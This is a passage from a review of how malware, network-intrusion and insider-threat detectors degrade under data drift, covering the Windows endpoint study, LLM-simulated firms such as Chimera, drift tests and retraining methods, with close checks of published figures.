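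The choice of features mattered more than the choice of algorithm, although the researchers used default settings and did no fine-tuning. Static features, the kind Drebin uses, include the permissions an app requests. Dynamic features record what the app does while it runs, which here meant how often it made each of 288 system calls. In a shuffled test, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) had an accuracy of about 98% with static features and 94% with dynamic ones. With training data from 2008 to 2014 and later test data, the researchers report 95% for static features and 76% for dynamic ones. They attribute the larger drop to the behaviour of running malware, which changes more over time than the static features do.

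Troid compares text features, based on the names of the functions an app calls, with images made by turning an app's raw bytes into pixels. The table gives the accuracy of one algorithm, gradient boosting, after the two classes were balanced, so random guessing would score about 0.50.

| Features | Trained on 2019–2020, tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 | Trained on 2019–2022, tested on 2023 |
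|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function-call text | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Greyscale images | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Colour images | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Scores for the text features fell fastest and were no better than chance by 2023. Scores for the colour images did not fall, but they started so low that they had little room to drop. Training on newer data raised the scores for both kinds of image to about 0.80 but barely improved those for text. I would not put much weight on the text result.

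 Only 32 malicious apps from 2023 had usable function-call data, and the balancing procedure made up the numbers with synthetic examples.

Sabbah and colleagues also report that accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.55 after balancing, with the same training years and the same test year. They describe the drop as a sign that text features are prone to drift, but it is not a change over time. Before balancing, about 97% of the 2023 apps were harmless, so a detector that labelled every app harmless would have scored about 0.97.

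The researchers tested the language models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and LG's Exaone 3.5, by putting 30 labelled apps in the prompt, each reduced to 30 numbers, and asking for a one-word verdict on a new app. Exaone's median F1 was close to 1.00 on emulator data, but its scores fell in some years. Each test year contained only ten apps, so one wrong answer changed the accuracy by ten percentage points. A repeat with 20 test apps gave similar results, but 20 is still too few to show that language models resist drift.

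In the long KronoDroid series, detectors trained on data from real phones held up better over time than those trained on emulator data. For sorting malware into families, emulator data worked slightly better. Where a program runs therefore seems to matter as well as the date, and on Windows computers it matters a great deal.

### From the sandbox to people's own computers

A sandbox is an isolated machine in which analysts can run a suspicious program and record its actions, such as creating files or starting other programs. Most research on behavioural malware detection uses these records, called traces, for both training and testing. On an office computer there is no time for a sandbox run, so a security product has to classify the program by its actions on that computer.

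Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, tested how a detector performs when moved between sandboxes and customers' computers. They used about a million traces that an anti-malware vendor had recorded on its customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from roughly 26,000 programs, only about 900 of them malicious, that customers had run in ordinary use and the vendor's earlier checks had failed to classify. The researchers added sandbox traces of about 150,000 programs from the same period. They trained on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested on later ones.

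They tested three published types of model and set each threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate. The table gives the approximate detection rate of the best type.

| Training traces | Test traces | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | 17% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | 49% |
| Sandbox, with fixes | Endpoint | 22% |
| Endpoint, with fixes | Endpoint | 52% |

The endpoint test set held about 400 malicious and 8,100 harmless programs. At a false alarm rate of 1%, each detector wrongly flags about 81 harmless programs. The sandbox-trained detector catches about 68 of the malicious programs, and the endpoint-trained one catches about 196.

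Even 17% is an overestimate, because the researchers chose the best versions of each model by their results on the test data. They had too few malicious programs for a separate validation set. When they chose versions of the same model by their results in the training sandbox, as a developer without endpoint data would have to, the detection rate on endpoints was 11%.

#### Harmless programs had changed too

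Kaya and colleagues ran a drift detector, which tests whether incoming data still resemble the training data. At a threshold that rejected 10% of familiar sandbox traces, it rejected 53% of the malicious endpoint traces and 39% of the harmless ones. The studies in which drift affected mainly malware compared data from different dates. This test compared sandboxes with ordinary computers, and the drift affected harmless programs as well.

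Declining to judge unfamiliar programs did not help the malware detector enough. At a stricter setting, the drift detector set aside 68% of the malicious traces and 46% of the harmless ones, and the detection rate on the accepted traces rose to about 26%. Someone would still have to deal with the programs set aside, a problem that belongs with the methods for rejection and retraining.

#### Why the detection rate fell

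Part of the loss occurs because blocklists, signatures and static classifiers deal with the easy files first, leaving the behavioural detector with the files they could not classify. When the researchers changed the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to match the mix on endpoints, the detection rate fell from 93% to 63% on the same sandbox computers because the cases were harder.

Many studies leave out borderline files, those that only some antivirus engines flag, which makes their tests easier. Pendlebury and colleagues, for example, excluded apps that one to three engines had flagged. Kaya and colleagues used a wider definition and counted 28% of programs in the endpoint test set as borderline. Leaving these out would have raised the endpoint-trained detector's rate from about 50% to 67%.

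The harmless programs were also hard to classify. Updates to Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus, made up almost 8% of them. These updates make sensitive changes to a computer, and the detector gave them suspicion scores about two and a half times the average for harmless traces.

Programs also behave differently from one computer to another. The researchers measured the distance between traces, where a higher number means less overlap. For the Opera web browser, the average distance was 0.05 between traces from the same sandbox and 0.69 between traces from different customers' computers. User behaviour is one reason. The launcher for the game platform Roblox either downloads a long list of files or starts a game, depending on what the user clicks. Neither sandbox recorded a game starting, so a detector trained on sandbox traces had no examples of that behaviour.

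The third cause was misleading cues. In one sandbox, files from the Sogou Explorer browser appeared in the traces of 9% of programs, all of them malicious, because of how that sandbox was set up. On customers' computers, the browser's files appeared in 0.2% of the training programs, none of them malicious. Very short traces were also a misleading cue. Some malware stops when it recognises a sandbox, so the detector learned to treat short traces as suspicious, but on real computers they were no more likely than other traces to come from malware.

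#### How much the fixes helped

For the sandbox-trained detector, the researchers matched the mix of malware families in training to the mix on endpoints, which raised the detection rate from about 17% to 20%. They then penalised the model for representing two traces of the same program differently, so that it would rely less on details specific to one machine, and the rate rose to 22%. For the endpoint-trained detector, they gave borderline programs a label between harmless and malicious. This change and the same penalty together raised the rate from 49% to 52%. That gain is only about ten of the 400 malicious test programs, and the researchers had again selected models on the test data, so it may not carry over to other data.

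The detection rate rose with the amount of endpoint training data, from 35% with a quarter of it to 41% with half and 46% with all of it. Kaya and colleagues doubt that a larger dataset would raise the rate to 95%. But they acknowledge that a vendor has far more data than the roughly 500 malicious programs in the study's training set, so a commercial detector trained on endpoint traces may well do better than 49%.

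The behavioural detector's 49% detection rate applies to programs that had already passed the earlier checks, so it does not show that antivirus products miss half of all malware. If, for illustration, those checks stopped 95% of malware and the behavioural detector caught 49% of the rest, the whole product would stop about 97%. The researchers had no data with which to test a whole product.

### Ordinary changes in network traffic

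Network detectors face both kinds of change, since traffic varies from month to month and from one network to another. A common test trains a detector on one public dataset and tests it on a second. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a random forest had accuracies of 95.08% and 99.79% within two such datasets, but performed much worse when trained on one and tested on the other. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites several earlier studies with similar results, including one by Verkerken and colleagues on detectors that learn without labelled attacks. These results are useful evidence against installing a detector trained elsewhere without retraining it, but weaker evidence about the effect of changing habits within one firm, because two datasets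 can differ in equipment, attacks and labelling at once.

*Impact of Benign Connectivity Variations on Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes an experiment with detectors for encrypted traffic between industrial machines on a private 5G network. The researchers measured false alarms under baseline conditions, then varied how devices connected to the network, with no attack taking place. The detectors' false alarm rates roughly doubled, from 3.53–4.88% to 8.02–9.15%. Many of the false alarms coincided with the signalling that the network uses to manage connections, but not all did, so the connection changes may not explain the whole increase.

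The kind of detector also matters. *Tanchun* (2026), which presents a new method for detecting floods of web requests, reports a test using harmless traffic recorded at the same point on the internet on 1 and 8 January 2024. The researchers added the same types of attack to both days, then trained the detectors on the first day and tested them on the second. Anomaly detectors were more sensitive to the change between the two days than a classifier trained to recognise the attacks. This fits the earlier argument that baseline tools are most exposed when harmless activity changes. However, New Year's Day may be an unusual day to learn from, and the researchers were comparing rival methods with their own.

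*IDSMorph* (2026), another paper that tests its own method, reports the most dramatic figures. Its developers ran the method for a month on 2.268 billion traffic records, of which less than 0.0005% were malicious or anomalous. When they mixed in ordinary traffic from an internet backbone, false alarms pushed the F1 scores of some competing detectors below 5%, while IDSMorph's stayed above 99%.

At this base rate, even a very low false alarm rate can push F1 below 5%. If 0.0005% of records are malicious and a detector catches every one, its F1 falls to 5% once it flags about one harmless record in 5,000. That is a false alarm rate of 0.02%, far below the rates in the 5G experiment. At this traffic volume, it would still produce more than 400,000 false alarms a month, too many for a security team to handle.

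The developers' own result deserves some suspicion. They report a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 0.9999 for the month before they added the backbone traffic. Because there were at most about 11,000 malicious records, these figures imply only two or three false alarms in more than two billion records. A detection rate of 100% also assumes that the developers knew about every attack in live traffic, which seems implausible.

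Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, claim that even subtle changes in harmless traffic often sharply increase false positives in practice. The 5G experiment supports the direction of that claim, although a doubling is much milder than the collapse of the detectors that competed with IDSMorph. The size of the effect evidently depends on the network, the detector and the change, and none of these papers gives a typical figure.

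### What archived data leave out

Tests on archived data cannot show how people would respond to the detector being tested. The malware in the Android datasets reflects how its developers reacted to the defences of their day, but none of them had seen the model that a researcher trained years later. If criminals adapt to a specific product, its detection rate could fall faster than a time-ordered test suggests. An employee whose program the software keeps blocking might also change the data that the detector receives next, by asking for an exception or finding a way around the block. Records of staff activity, which researchers use to test insider detectors, have the same limitation.

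The tests also leave out much of what a vendor does. Kan and colleagues trained a detector on apps from 2014 and left it unchanged through 2018. A vendor that updates its models every week would probably never see such a decline, though it would have to pay for new labels. Commercial products also combine several methods, as in the Windows study, and their makers rarely let researchers examine the whole system. The tests may underestimate or overestimate how well these products work, since a vendor has more data than a university but may also have tested its product only on easy files.

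Kaya and colleagues cannot share the endpoint traces, but they will run anyone's trained detector on them and return a report. A vendor could use this to test its behavioural detector on cases that another company's product had failed to settle, although the cases date from 2018.

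## Insider detectors tested on records of staff activity

Firms rarely release logs of staff activity because, unlike malicious files, the logs expose people's private lives, including when they arrive, whom they write to and which websites they visit. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, also point to how much work labelling takes, since a large company can generate millions of log entries a day and somebody has to decide which ones belong to an attack. Most firms also have few confirmed insiders to label.

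Researchers test insider detectors mostly on records they have created for the purpose. The results depend heavily on how they created the activity of the ordinary staff and the thieves.

### Invented staff and recruited students

The most widely used records come from the *Insider Threat Test Dataset* (2020), which Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division made with the company ExactData. DARPA, a US defence research agency, sponsored the work. Software generated both the ordinary and the malicious employees, along with their logins, file accesses, emails, web visits and device use. Yu and colleagues describe this behaviour as rule-based and repetitive, and they reproduce a CERT email that is a jumble of sentences about the ballet *Sylvia*.

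Glasser and Lindauer discuss the limits of synthetic records in *Bridging the Gap*, the paper behind the CERT data. According to Beadles and Cain's *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026), Glasser and Lindauer hold that such data can confirm that a detector finds a well-defined anomaly, but should not substitute for real use.

Two scores "on CERT" may also come from different tests. Release 4.2 has 70 malicious users among 1,000, while release 6.2 has 5 among 4,000. Beadles and Cain trained their detector mainly on the normal activity, before and after the attack, of users who turn malicious. A company can't do this because it doesn't know in advance who will steal.

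*TWOS* recorded the keyboards, mice, files, emails and logins of real students, who competed in six teams of four for five days. It contains 320 hours of activity, or about 13 hours per student, including 18 hours in which a student posed as somebody else and at least two cases of a traitor. In an email that Yu and colleagues reproduce, the organisers announce a "wild card period" in which one team member at a time may log in to a certain machine with temporary credentials. The sessions under a false identity probably began this way, so these intruders had permission and a time limit, and they did not risk losing a job. The ordinary activity is also unusual, because students tried denial-of-service attacks and ways of hiding their actions to get ahead in the game.

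Other researchers combine real and invented behaviour. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, inserted fictional attacks into the records of real computer users. In the *System for Prediction and Early Detection of Insider Attacks (SPEDIA) Dataset* (2025), technically trained people carried out the attacks during a 30-day exercise, while a model of job roles generated the harmless activity. The first method seems better suited to measuring false alarms because its harmless activity comes from real staff. However, if the inserted attacks differ from real users' activity for some technical reason, a detector may learn to recognise that difference instead of the malicious behaviour.

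### Firms staffed by language models

Language models can now produce synthetic records of staff activity cheaply. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write system logs in which 1% of the messages were insider threats, and tested whether that model and GPT-4o could detect the threats. A model may detect threats more easily if it wrote them itself.

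Yu and colleagues went further and simulated whole firms. Their software, Chimera, simulates a game studio, an investment company and a medical institution, each with 20 employees, for a month. Every employee consists of language-model agents with a job, a personality and a separate virtual computer. One profile describes a lead programmer who enjoys mentoring and likes to work until about eight in the evening. The employees draw up a schedule each morning and revise it after meetings and conversations.

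The malicious employees receive an attack goal and carry on with their normal jobs. Chimera uses an attacker's schedule to choose a suitable time for the attack, then automatically labels the resulting log entries. The 15 scenarios include theft of company secrets, sabotage, fraud and the use of a colleague's account, and two involve people who do harm unintentionally. Yu and colleagues drew the scenarios from public records of real incidents. They call the dataset ChimeraLog.

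Five security experts rated the realism of 100 log entries each from ChimeraLog, CERT and TWOS, half of them from attacks. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 1.78 for CERT, 4.25 for TWOS and 4.20 for ChimeraLog. The experts agreed closely with one another, and their main complaint about CERT was its meaningless text.

The ratings are less informative about behaviour. Yu and colleagues found the timing of activity in CERT normal, while the TWOS students were active around the clock, unlike people at most companies. Sensible wording makes a single email convincing, but it doesn't affect the detectors in the study, which used daily summaries of each user's activity, such as the number of emails.

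### Detectors that flagged everyone

Yu and colleagues then tested four published types of detector. The support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary between malicious and harmless user-days, and the convolutional network (CNN) detects patterns over several days. The graph network (GCN) also uses connections between users, while DS-IID learns both to reconstruct normal logs and to classify attacks. Each was trained on CERT, and the table shows how it performed on held-out CERT data and on the simulated game studio.

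| Detector | F1 on CERT | F1 at the game studio | Detection rate at the game studio | Precision at the game studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.907 | 0.462 | 100% | 30.0% |
| CNN | 0.924 | 0.462 | 100% | 30.0% |
| GCN | 0.935 | 0.462 | 100% | 30.0% |
| DS-IID | 0.955 | 0.471 | 70.5% | 35.4% |

The results at the other two firms were almost the same. The detector reached a 100% detection rate by flagging every case, so its precision equals the share of cases that are malicious, here 30%. Out of 1,000 user-days, it would catch all 300 malicious ones and raise false alarms on all 700 others, a false alarm rate of 100%. A security team would get the same result by investigating every employee every day.

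Flagging everything would have scored an F1 of 0.462 on the test data, where 30% of days were malicious, but only about 0.0025 if 5 in 4,000 cases had been malicious. DS-IID did not flag everything, but its precision was only slightly above the 30% it would have reached by picking days at random.

The collapse shows that these detectors had learned something about CERT's invented staff that did not hold for Chimera's. This is possibly because a day in Chimera's simulated firms involves far more activity than any day in CERT, which could lead a detector trained on CERT to classify every day as malicious.

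#### Problems with the published figures

The abstract of *Chimera* gives an average F1 of 0.83 on ChimeraLog and 0.99 on CERT for detectors trained and tested on the same data. The main results table gives averages of about 0.76 and 0.93, and no detector in the table reaches either of the abstract's figures. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), a later benchmark, repeats the higher figures from the abstract.

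The tables are also inconsistent about how common malicious cases were. Yu and colleagues write that they kept each dataset's original proportions. But the accuracy, precision and detection rate for the CERT tests imply that about a third of cases were malicious with DS-IID and two-thirds with the SVM. Both shares are far higher than the proportion of malicious users in release 6.2, which is 5 in 4,000.

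If one user-day in 1,000 were malicious and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, DS-IID's precision on CERT would be about 5% instead of the reported 96%. The finding that three detectors flagged everything is better supported, because their accuracy, precision and F1 are all consistent with it.

#### Training on one firm and testing on another

When Yu and colleagues trained on the simulated firms and tested on CERT, the SVM, CNN and GCN made the opposite error, missing between half and four-fifths of the malicious cases. DS-IID did much better, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.80.

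Yu and colleagues conclude that training on ChimeraLog generalises better than training on CERT. DS-IID's results support this, but the other three detectors averaged an F1 of about 0.44 on CERT, slightly less than they got by flagging everything at the simulated firms. Yu and colleagues are also comparing their own dataset with its main rival. DS-IID's precision was 85% in all nine tests that began with a simulated firm, which is odd because the share of malicious cases should have differed between test sets.

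Testing a detector at a simulated firm other than the one it was trained on is closer to installing it at a new company. An SVM trained at the medical institution scored 0.72 there and 0.25 at the game studio. DS-IID's score fell by no more than 0.05 in any move between the three firms. The same software and language models produced all three firms, so they probably differ less than real companies do, and a detector that passes this test may still fail at a real firm.

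In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on labelled spam and a public collection of real emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The classifier did not transfer to emails about running technical facilities, where a request for remote access or a firmware update may be routine. After further training on these emails, it reached an F1 score of 0.974.

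This is encouraging for a firm that can label its own mail, although Kausar and colleagues generated the 2,000 facilities emails from templates. They kept related templates together when dividing the data, which stops a detector from scoring well by memorising one template. The emails still vary much less than those in a real inbox.

### The habits of simulated employees

Behaviour varies from person to person and from day to day in ways that a simulation may not reproduce. In Chimera, some of the variation comes from the choice of language model. Given the same instructions, simulated employees run by OpenAI's model finished work at 19:48 on average, and those run by DeepSeek's finished at 22:47. The DeepSeek employees often kept revising a document without agreeing that it was finished. A detector trained on these logs would learn that late work is normal, even though the late hours came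 from the language model's behaviour and not from human causes such as deadlines or ambition.

Simulated employees make different mistakes from real ones. Those run by Google's Gemini failed at 22.5% of small tasks on the first attempt. Across the models, about 85% of failures came from misusing a software tool, for instance by calling a function that did not exist, whereas a real accountant is more likely to send a file to the wrong client.

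The volume of activity is also hard to believe. Yu and colleagues report about 200 million login records. Even if all three language models had run all three firms for a full month, that total would mean about 37,000 logins per employee per day. Either the total is wrong or the simulated staff log in far more often than any person could. Experts who rate 100 separate entries cannot notice this.

A month is also too short to capture many of the changes that make a baseline inaccurate, such as a promotion, parental leave or the end of the financial year. Yu and colleagues plan longer simulations with staff turnover and seasonal work. A detection rate on ChimeraLog measures how well a tool finds simulated thieves among simulated colleagues. The tool could do worse in practice if real staff behave less regularly, or better if real thieves are clumsier than Chimera's, and it is impossible to tell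 from the simulation which effect is larger.

### Blaming the victim of a phone scam

In *OrgForge-IT*, an ordinary program decides all the facts, and language models only write the text of messages and emails. Flynt objects to letting language models decide the facts because one might write a chat message that places an incident at three in the morning and a support ticket that places it at nine, with no way to tell which is right. Using a program keeps the labels consistent with the events by design, although its rules may still represent office life poorly.

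The dataset covers 51 days and 2,904 records, of which 106 relate to three problem employees. Jordan carelessly publishes a password or access key with his code. Tasha is resentful, works at odd hours and reads other departments' tickets. Jax steals data and keeps his messages deliberately neutral. Flynt had ten language models read the logs, choose employees to investigate and give a verdict on each.

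The hardest case concerned Chris, who had done nothing wrong. Jax phoned him, obtained access to his account and logged in as him 17 minutes later. All ten models connected the call with the login, but eight judged Chris suspicious or a likely threat, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him. Jax's session came from a home internet address and a Mac, while Chris normally used an iPhone or Android device and was doing his usual work that day. Some of the models that blamed Chris had noted his normal sessions but did not conclude that someone else had used his account.

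When an account departs from its baseline, that is evidence about the account, and who was using it has to be established separately. It is less clear how often language models confuse an account with its user, because the two better models differed from the other eight only in their verdict on one invented employee.

Flynt's results also show that a good final score can hide many false alarms. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek v3.2 both had an F1 of 0.80 for their verdicts. In a period before any of the misconduct began, DeepSeek flagged one of 48 innocent employees and Llama flagged 39. Llama's later investigations cleared nearly everyone it had wrongly flagged, so the errors barely affected its F1, but a company using it would still have investigated most of its staff.

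These scores exclude Jordan because the models investigated someone only after two warning signs, and his single slip produced one. That rule suits a thief who leaves several traces but will miss an employee who makes one serious mistake. Flynt added a separate scan for exposed passwords to catch such cases.

The logs also contain hints that a real investigator would not have. Suspicious logins have a field stating that no related activity is expected, and other fields connect the phone call to the login and the last stage of Jax's theft to its first. Without these hints, the models might find the events harder to piece together. But the scoring was sometimes too harsh. When Flynt removed the list of approved terms from the instructions, Opus called Chris a victim of social engineering and described the phone scam, but the scoring program recorded a miss because the wording did not match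 its list.

### A merger in the middle of a run

*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same staff change their behaviour partway through, whereas most of these tests compare one set of staff with another. The researchers used CERT release 6.2 and added simulated decisions by the attackers. Each day, their method estimates how likely each user is to be malicious. Once the estimate passes a threshold, a committee of 25 simulated reviewers, some of them compromised, recommends a response such as closer monitoring or suspension.

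Before any change in behaviour, with a threshold of 0.75 and three compromised reviewers, the method acted against 28.3% of malicious users, or between one and two of the five, before data left the company. It also acted against 1.54% of innocent users at some point, or about 60 people. A higher threshold would have spared some of them, but at 0.90 the method rarely acted before the data left.

To simulate the merger, the researchers shifted the average of the harmless signals by 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, on day 5, 10 or 15, and left the attacks unchanged. The time to detection stayed bounded whichever day the shift began, but false alarms increased the longer the new behaviour lasted. The rise in false alarms matches the earlier worked example.

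The test's design partly explains the result for detection time, because the attackers did not change. In a real merger, insiders' habits would probably change too, and people who expect to lose their jobs might start copying files. A merger would also affect some departments far more than others. The run lasted about a month, so "bounded" is a modest claim, and the researchers repeated the merger test only twice.

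The method's speed also depends on how the simulated insiders make decisions. The researchers assumed that insiders act on impulse and give too little weight to later punishment. Without this assumption, detection took 1.7 to 4.5 days longer. The researchers acknowledge that a patient insider could steal more slowly and keep his activity within the range of ordinary variation. They think documented insiders seldom do this, but insiders who do may be missing from the documented cases.

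To bring the false alarms back down, the researchers suggest having the detector relearn normal behaviour after a merger. Companies usually schedule mergers in advance, so a security team can plan when to do this. The team has no date to plan around when staff gradually start working later or a department adopts new software without telling anyone.

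## Detecting drift and retraining the detector

A security team that isn't told about a change in how staff work has to find it in the data. To retrain the detector, the team usually needs new examples labelled malicious or harmless. The remedies for drift differ mainly in where these labels come from and how much analyst time they take.

### Comparing new data with old

A drift detector needs no labels to compare recent data with the training data, and no analyst time until it raises an alarm. Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, use a permutation test. Their model gives every traffic record a probability of being normal, and the test then works as follows:

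1. Make one histogram of these probabilities for the old records and another for the new ones, and measure the distance between the two.
2. Mix all the records, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measure the distance again. Repeat this many times.
3. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the random ones, conclude that the data have changed.

At the 1% level, "nearly all" means 99%, so the test raises a false alarm in one of every hundred comparisons where nothing has changed.

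A drift alarm means only that the data look different. The security tool may still be working well, as in the earlier example of the travelling salespeople. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, note that researchers consider it more reliable to monitor a model's errors directly. But this requires labels, which new malware generally lacks.

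### Drift detectors that cry wolf

Suppose a team runs 200 independent drift tests a day, each at the 1% level, and nothing changes. It will get 200 × 0.01 = 2 false drift alarms a day on average. The chance of at least one is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

In a 30-day month, the team would get about 60 false alarms and have only about four days without one. Real features are rarely independent. For example, a login's country and internet provider tend to change together. False alarms would therefore cluster, so the team would get the same number on average but have more days without any.

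A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 200 tests then uses a level of 0.005%, and the chance of any false alarm in a day falls to about 1%. However, the tests become less sensitive, because an average would have to move by about 4.1 standard errors instead of 2.6 to trigger an alarm.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms from five drift detectors over 30 simulated days. Every day's batch came from the same census data on income, with 14 features, so there was no drift to find. One of the detectors was the population stability index (PSI), which is widely used in industry:

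$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_{i}(a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

The test divides a feature's values into bins, where e_i is the share of the training data in bin i and a_i is the share of the new batch in that bin. Singh used ten equally full bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2. With batches of 50 people, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. The average number of days with an alarm fell to 29 with batches of 100, 12.2 with 150 and 1.6 with 200.

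Small batches can produce a high PSI by chance. A batch of 50 puts about five people in each bin, and chance can easily change that count by two. If half the bins hold three people and the other half seven, PSI is already 0.17. With 14 features, at least one will probably exceed 0.2. A team monitoring a department of 50 people would have the same problem.

The study's other figures are harder to rely on. At the 5% level, even a single test should raise a false alarm on an average of 1.5 of 30 days, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one feature at a time, averaged no more than 0.4. Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show the same counts with and without it. The PSI result is more convincing because the arithmetic supports it.

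A drift detector can also raise few alarms because it misses real changes. In this study, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares many features at once, raised few false alarms but detected almost none of the drift that Singh introduced, even when people's ages shifted by 20 years.

### Retraining only after a drift alarm

Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested whether drift alarms could replace retraining at fixed intervals. They used 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families and trained classifiers to tell one family from another. They sorted each family's apps by date and split them into batches of 50. Their drift detector draws a boundary around most of the apps in one batch. If the ratio of apps outside the boundary to apps inside it changes enough in a later batch, the classifier is due for retraining.

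| Retraining of a neural network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% |
| After a drift alarm | 94.9% |
| Every batch | 96.7% |

Retraining only after alarms took about 65% fewer retrainings than retraining on every batch. MMD did almost as well in this experiment, with 93.8% accuracy, but was nearly useless on Singh's data. A team therefore has to test a drift detector on its own data before relying on it.

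The experiment does not show that a team could do the same with unlabelled files. Each batch in the drift test contained apps from only one family, so somebody had already sorted them. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned their classifiers on the test data, because they had too few apps for a separate validation set, and they describe the resulting accuracy as an upper bound. The finding that teams can retrain less often with little loss is still useful, especially where computing time is expensive.

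### Passing difficult cases to experts

A detector can pass a case to a person instead of classifying it, which researchers call rejection. In active learning, experts label selected cases and the detector retrains on them. Both methods take analysts' time.

*DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) combined the two in a malware detector trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The detector labels each Android app malicious or harmless, or rejects it. A correct verdict earns a reward and a wrong one a penalty, and both are about ten times as large for malware. Rejecting an app that the detector would have misjudged earns a small reward, while rejecting one that it would have judged correctly brings a penalty ten times the reward it would have earned.

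They report average gains over standard detectors of 8.66 points in area under time (on a scale from 0 to 100) without the reject option and 10.90 with it. An earlier version of *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives results for different monthly budgets. The table shows the results for apps from 2014 to 2018 with the Drebin features, where the first year was used for training.

| Apps rejected per month | Apps labelled for retraining per month | DRMD | Best standard detector |
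|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 58.0 | 52.7 |
| 200 | 0 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| 0 | 50 | 71.4 | 69.5 |
| 0 | 400 | 73.4 | 81.6 |
| 200 | 200 | 77.2 | 73.2 |

On this dataset, the number of labels mattered more than the learning method. Fifty labels a month improved the best standard detector by about 17 points, while switching to DRMD without new labels gained about 5. With 400 labels a month, the standard detector scored 8 points higher than DRMD.

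Rejecting uncertain classifications without retraining hardly changed the standard detectors' results. The detectors may have misclassified many apps with high confidence, and rejection would not have removed those errors.

McFadden and colleagues cite estimates that an average company can review about 80 apps a day by hand, and that Google's app store receives up to 10,000 new apps a day. Labelling 50 apps a month would therefore take a company less than a day each month. Those 50 labels cover more than 1% of the dataset's roughly 4,300 apps a month, but they would cover only about one in 6,000 in a store that receives 10,000 apps a day, so the benefit might be smaller there.

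One version of DRMD received new labels only for apps that the detector had rejected. At the highest rejection cost, it rejected fewer than three apps a month on this dataset and scored 53.7, compared with 58.9 for the corresponding version with no retraining. Adding a fixed budget of extra labels prevented this.

#### Which cases to label

In the *ADAPT* study, Alam and colleagues compared two ways of choosing 50 Android apps to label each month, using apps from July 2020 to December 2021. A detector based on decision trees had an F1 score of 62.5 out of 100 when they chose the apps at random, and 81.3 when they chose the apps it was least certain about.

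The second figure is puzzlingly high, because the same type of detector reached only 68.3 in the study's main experiment, when it retrained on the true labels of every app. The researchers tuned the models separately for the two experiments, so the scores may not be comparable. The advantage of uncertain cases over random ones is more reliable because both were tested in the same experiment.

The earlier example of 10,000 user-days illustrates this advantage. After the staff changed their habits and the team raised the threshold to 2.93, the tool missed 1.25 of the 5 malicious days on average. To find one of them, the team would have to read about 7,900 randomly chosen days without alerts, but only about 430 if it chose from days that scored between 2.33 and 2.93. It would still miss the malicious days that scored below 2.33, about one in ten of all malicious days.

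### Letting the detector label its own cases

In self-labelling, also called pseudo-labelling, the detector retrains on its own high-confidence verdicts as if they were correct. This takes no analyst time, and the detector can update before experts have examined the new cases.

Each month, *ADAPT* scores the new files, accepts the verdicts above a confidence threshold and retrains on these together with the original labelled data. It uses a lower threshold for malicious verdicts, because drift reduces the detector's confidence in them more. On one Android dataset, the starting thresholds for the decision-tree detector were 0.70 for malicious verdicts and 0.97 for harmless ones. *ADAPT* then adjusts each threshold τ towards the month's average confidence μ:

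$$\tau_{\text{new}}=\lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)\tau$$

The parameter λ controls how far the threshold moves. For example, if λ is 0.5 and average confidence in malicious verdicts is 0.60, the malicious threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.65.

On the 2020–21 apps, self-labelling raised F1 from 44.9 to 57.1, about half the improvement that true labels for every app would have brought. The detection rate rose from 34% to 43%, and the false alarm rate fell from 0.66% to 0.24%. For Windows and PDF malware, where drift was milder, the same decision-tree detector gained about one point of F1 or less. When Alam and colleagues combined self-labelling with the 50 expert labels a month, it added only 0.4 points. Self-labelling is most useful when experts aren't available, although the researchers needed labelled data from an earlier six-month period to tune it on the apps.

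The main danger is self-poisoning, in which a detector trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them. One older method that Alam and colleagues tested had a false alarm rate of 92% on a Windows dataset, while detectors that never retrained stayed below 6%. *ADAPT* reduced this problem but did not remove it. On another Android dataset, it cut the share of missed malware from 43% to 22% but raised the false alarm rate from 0.97% to 2.26%. That may be acceptable in that dataset, where 7% of apps are malicious, but not in a workplace where one user-day in 2,000 is malicious.

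Mousavipour and colleagues apply self-labelling to network traffic after their permutation test detects a shift. Their system selects a small set of old and new records that together represent the shift, then retrains on them. It also penalises changes to which records the model treats as similar, to limit catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses old knowledge as it learns new data.

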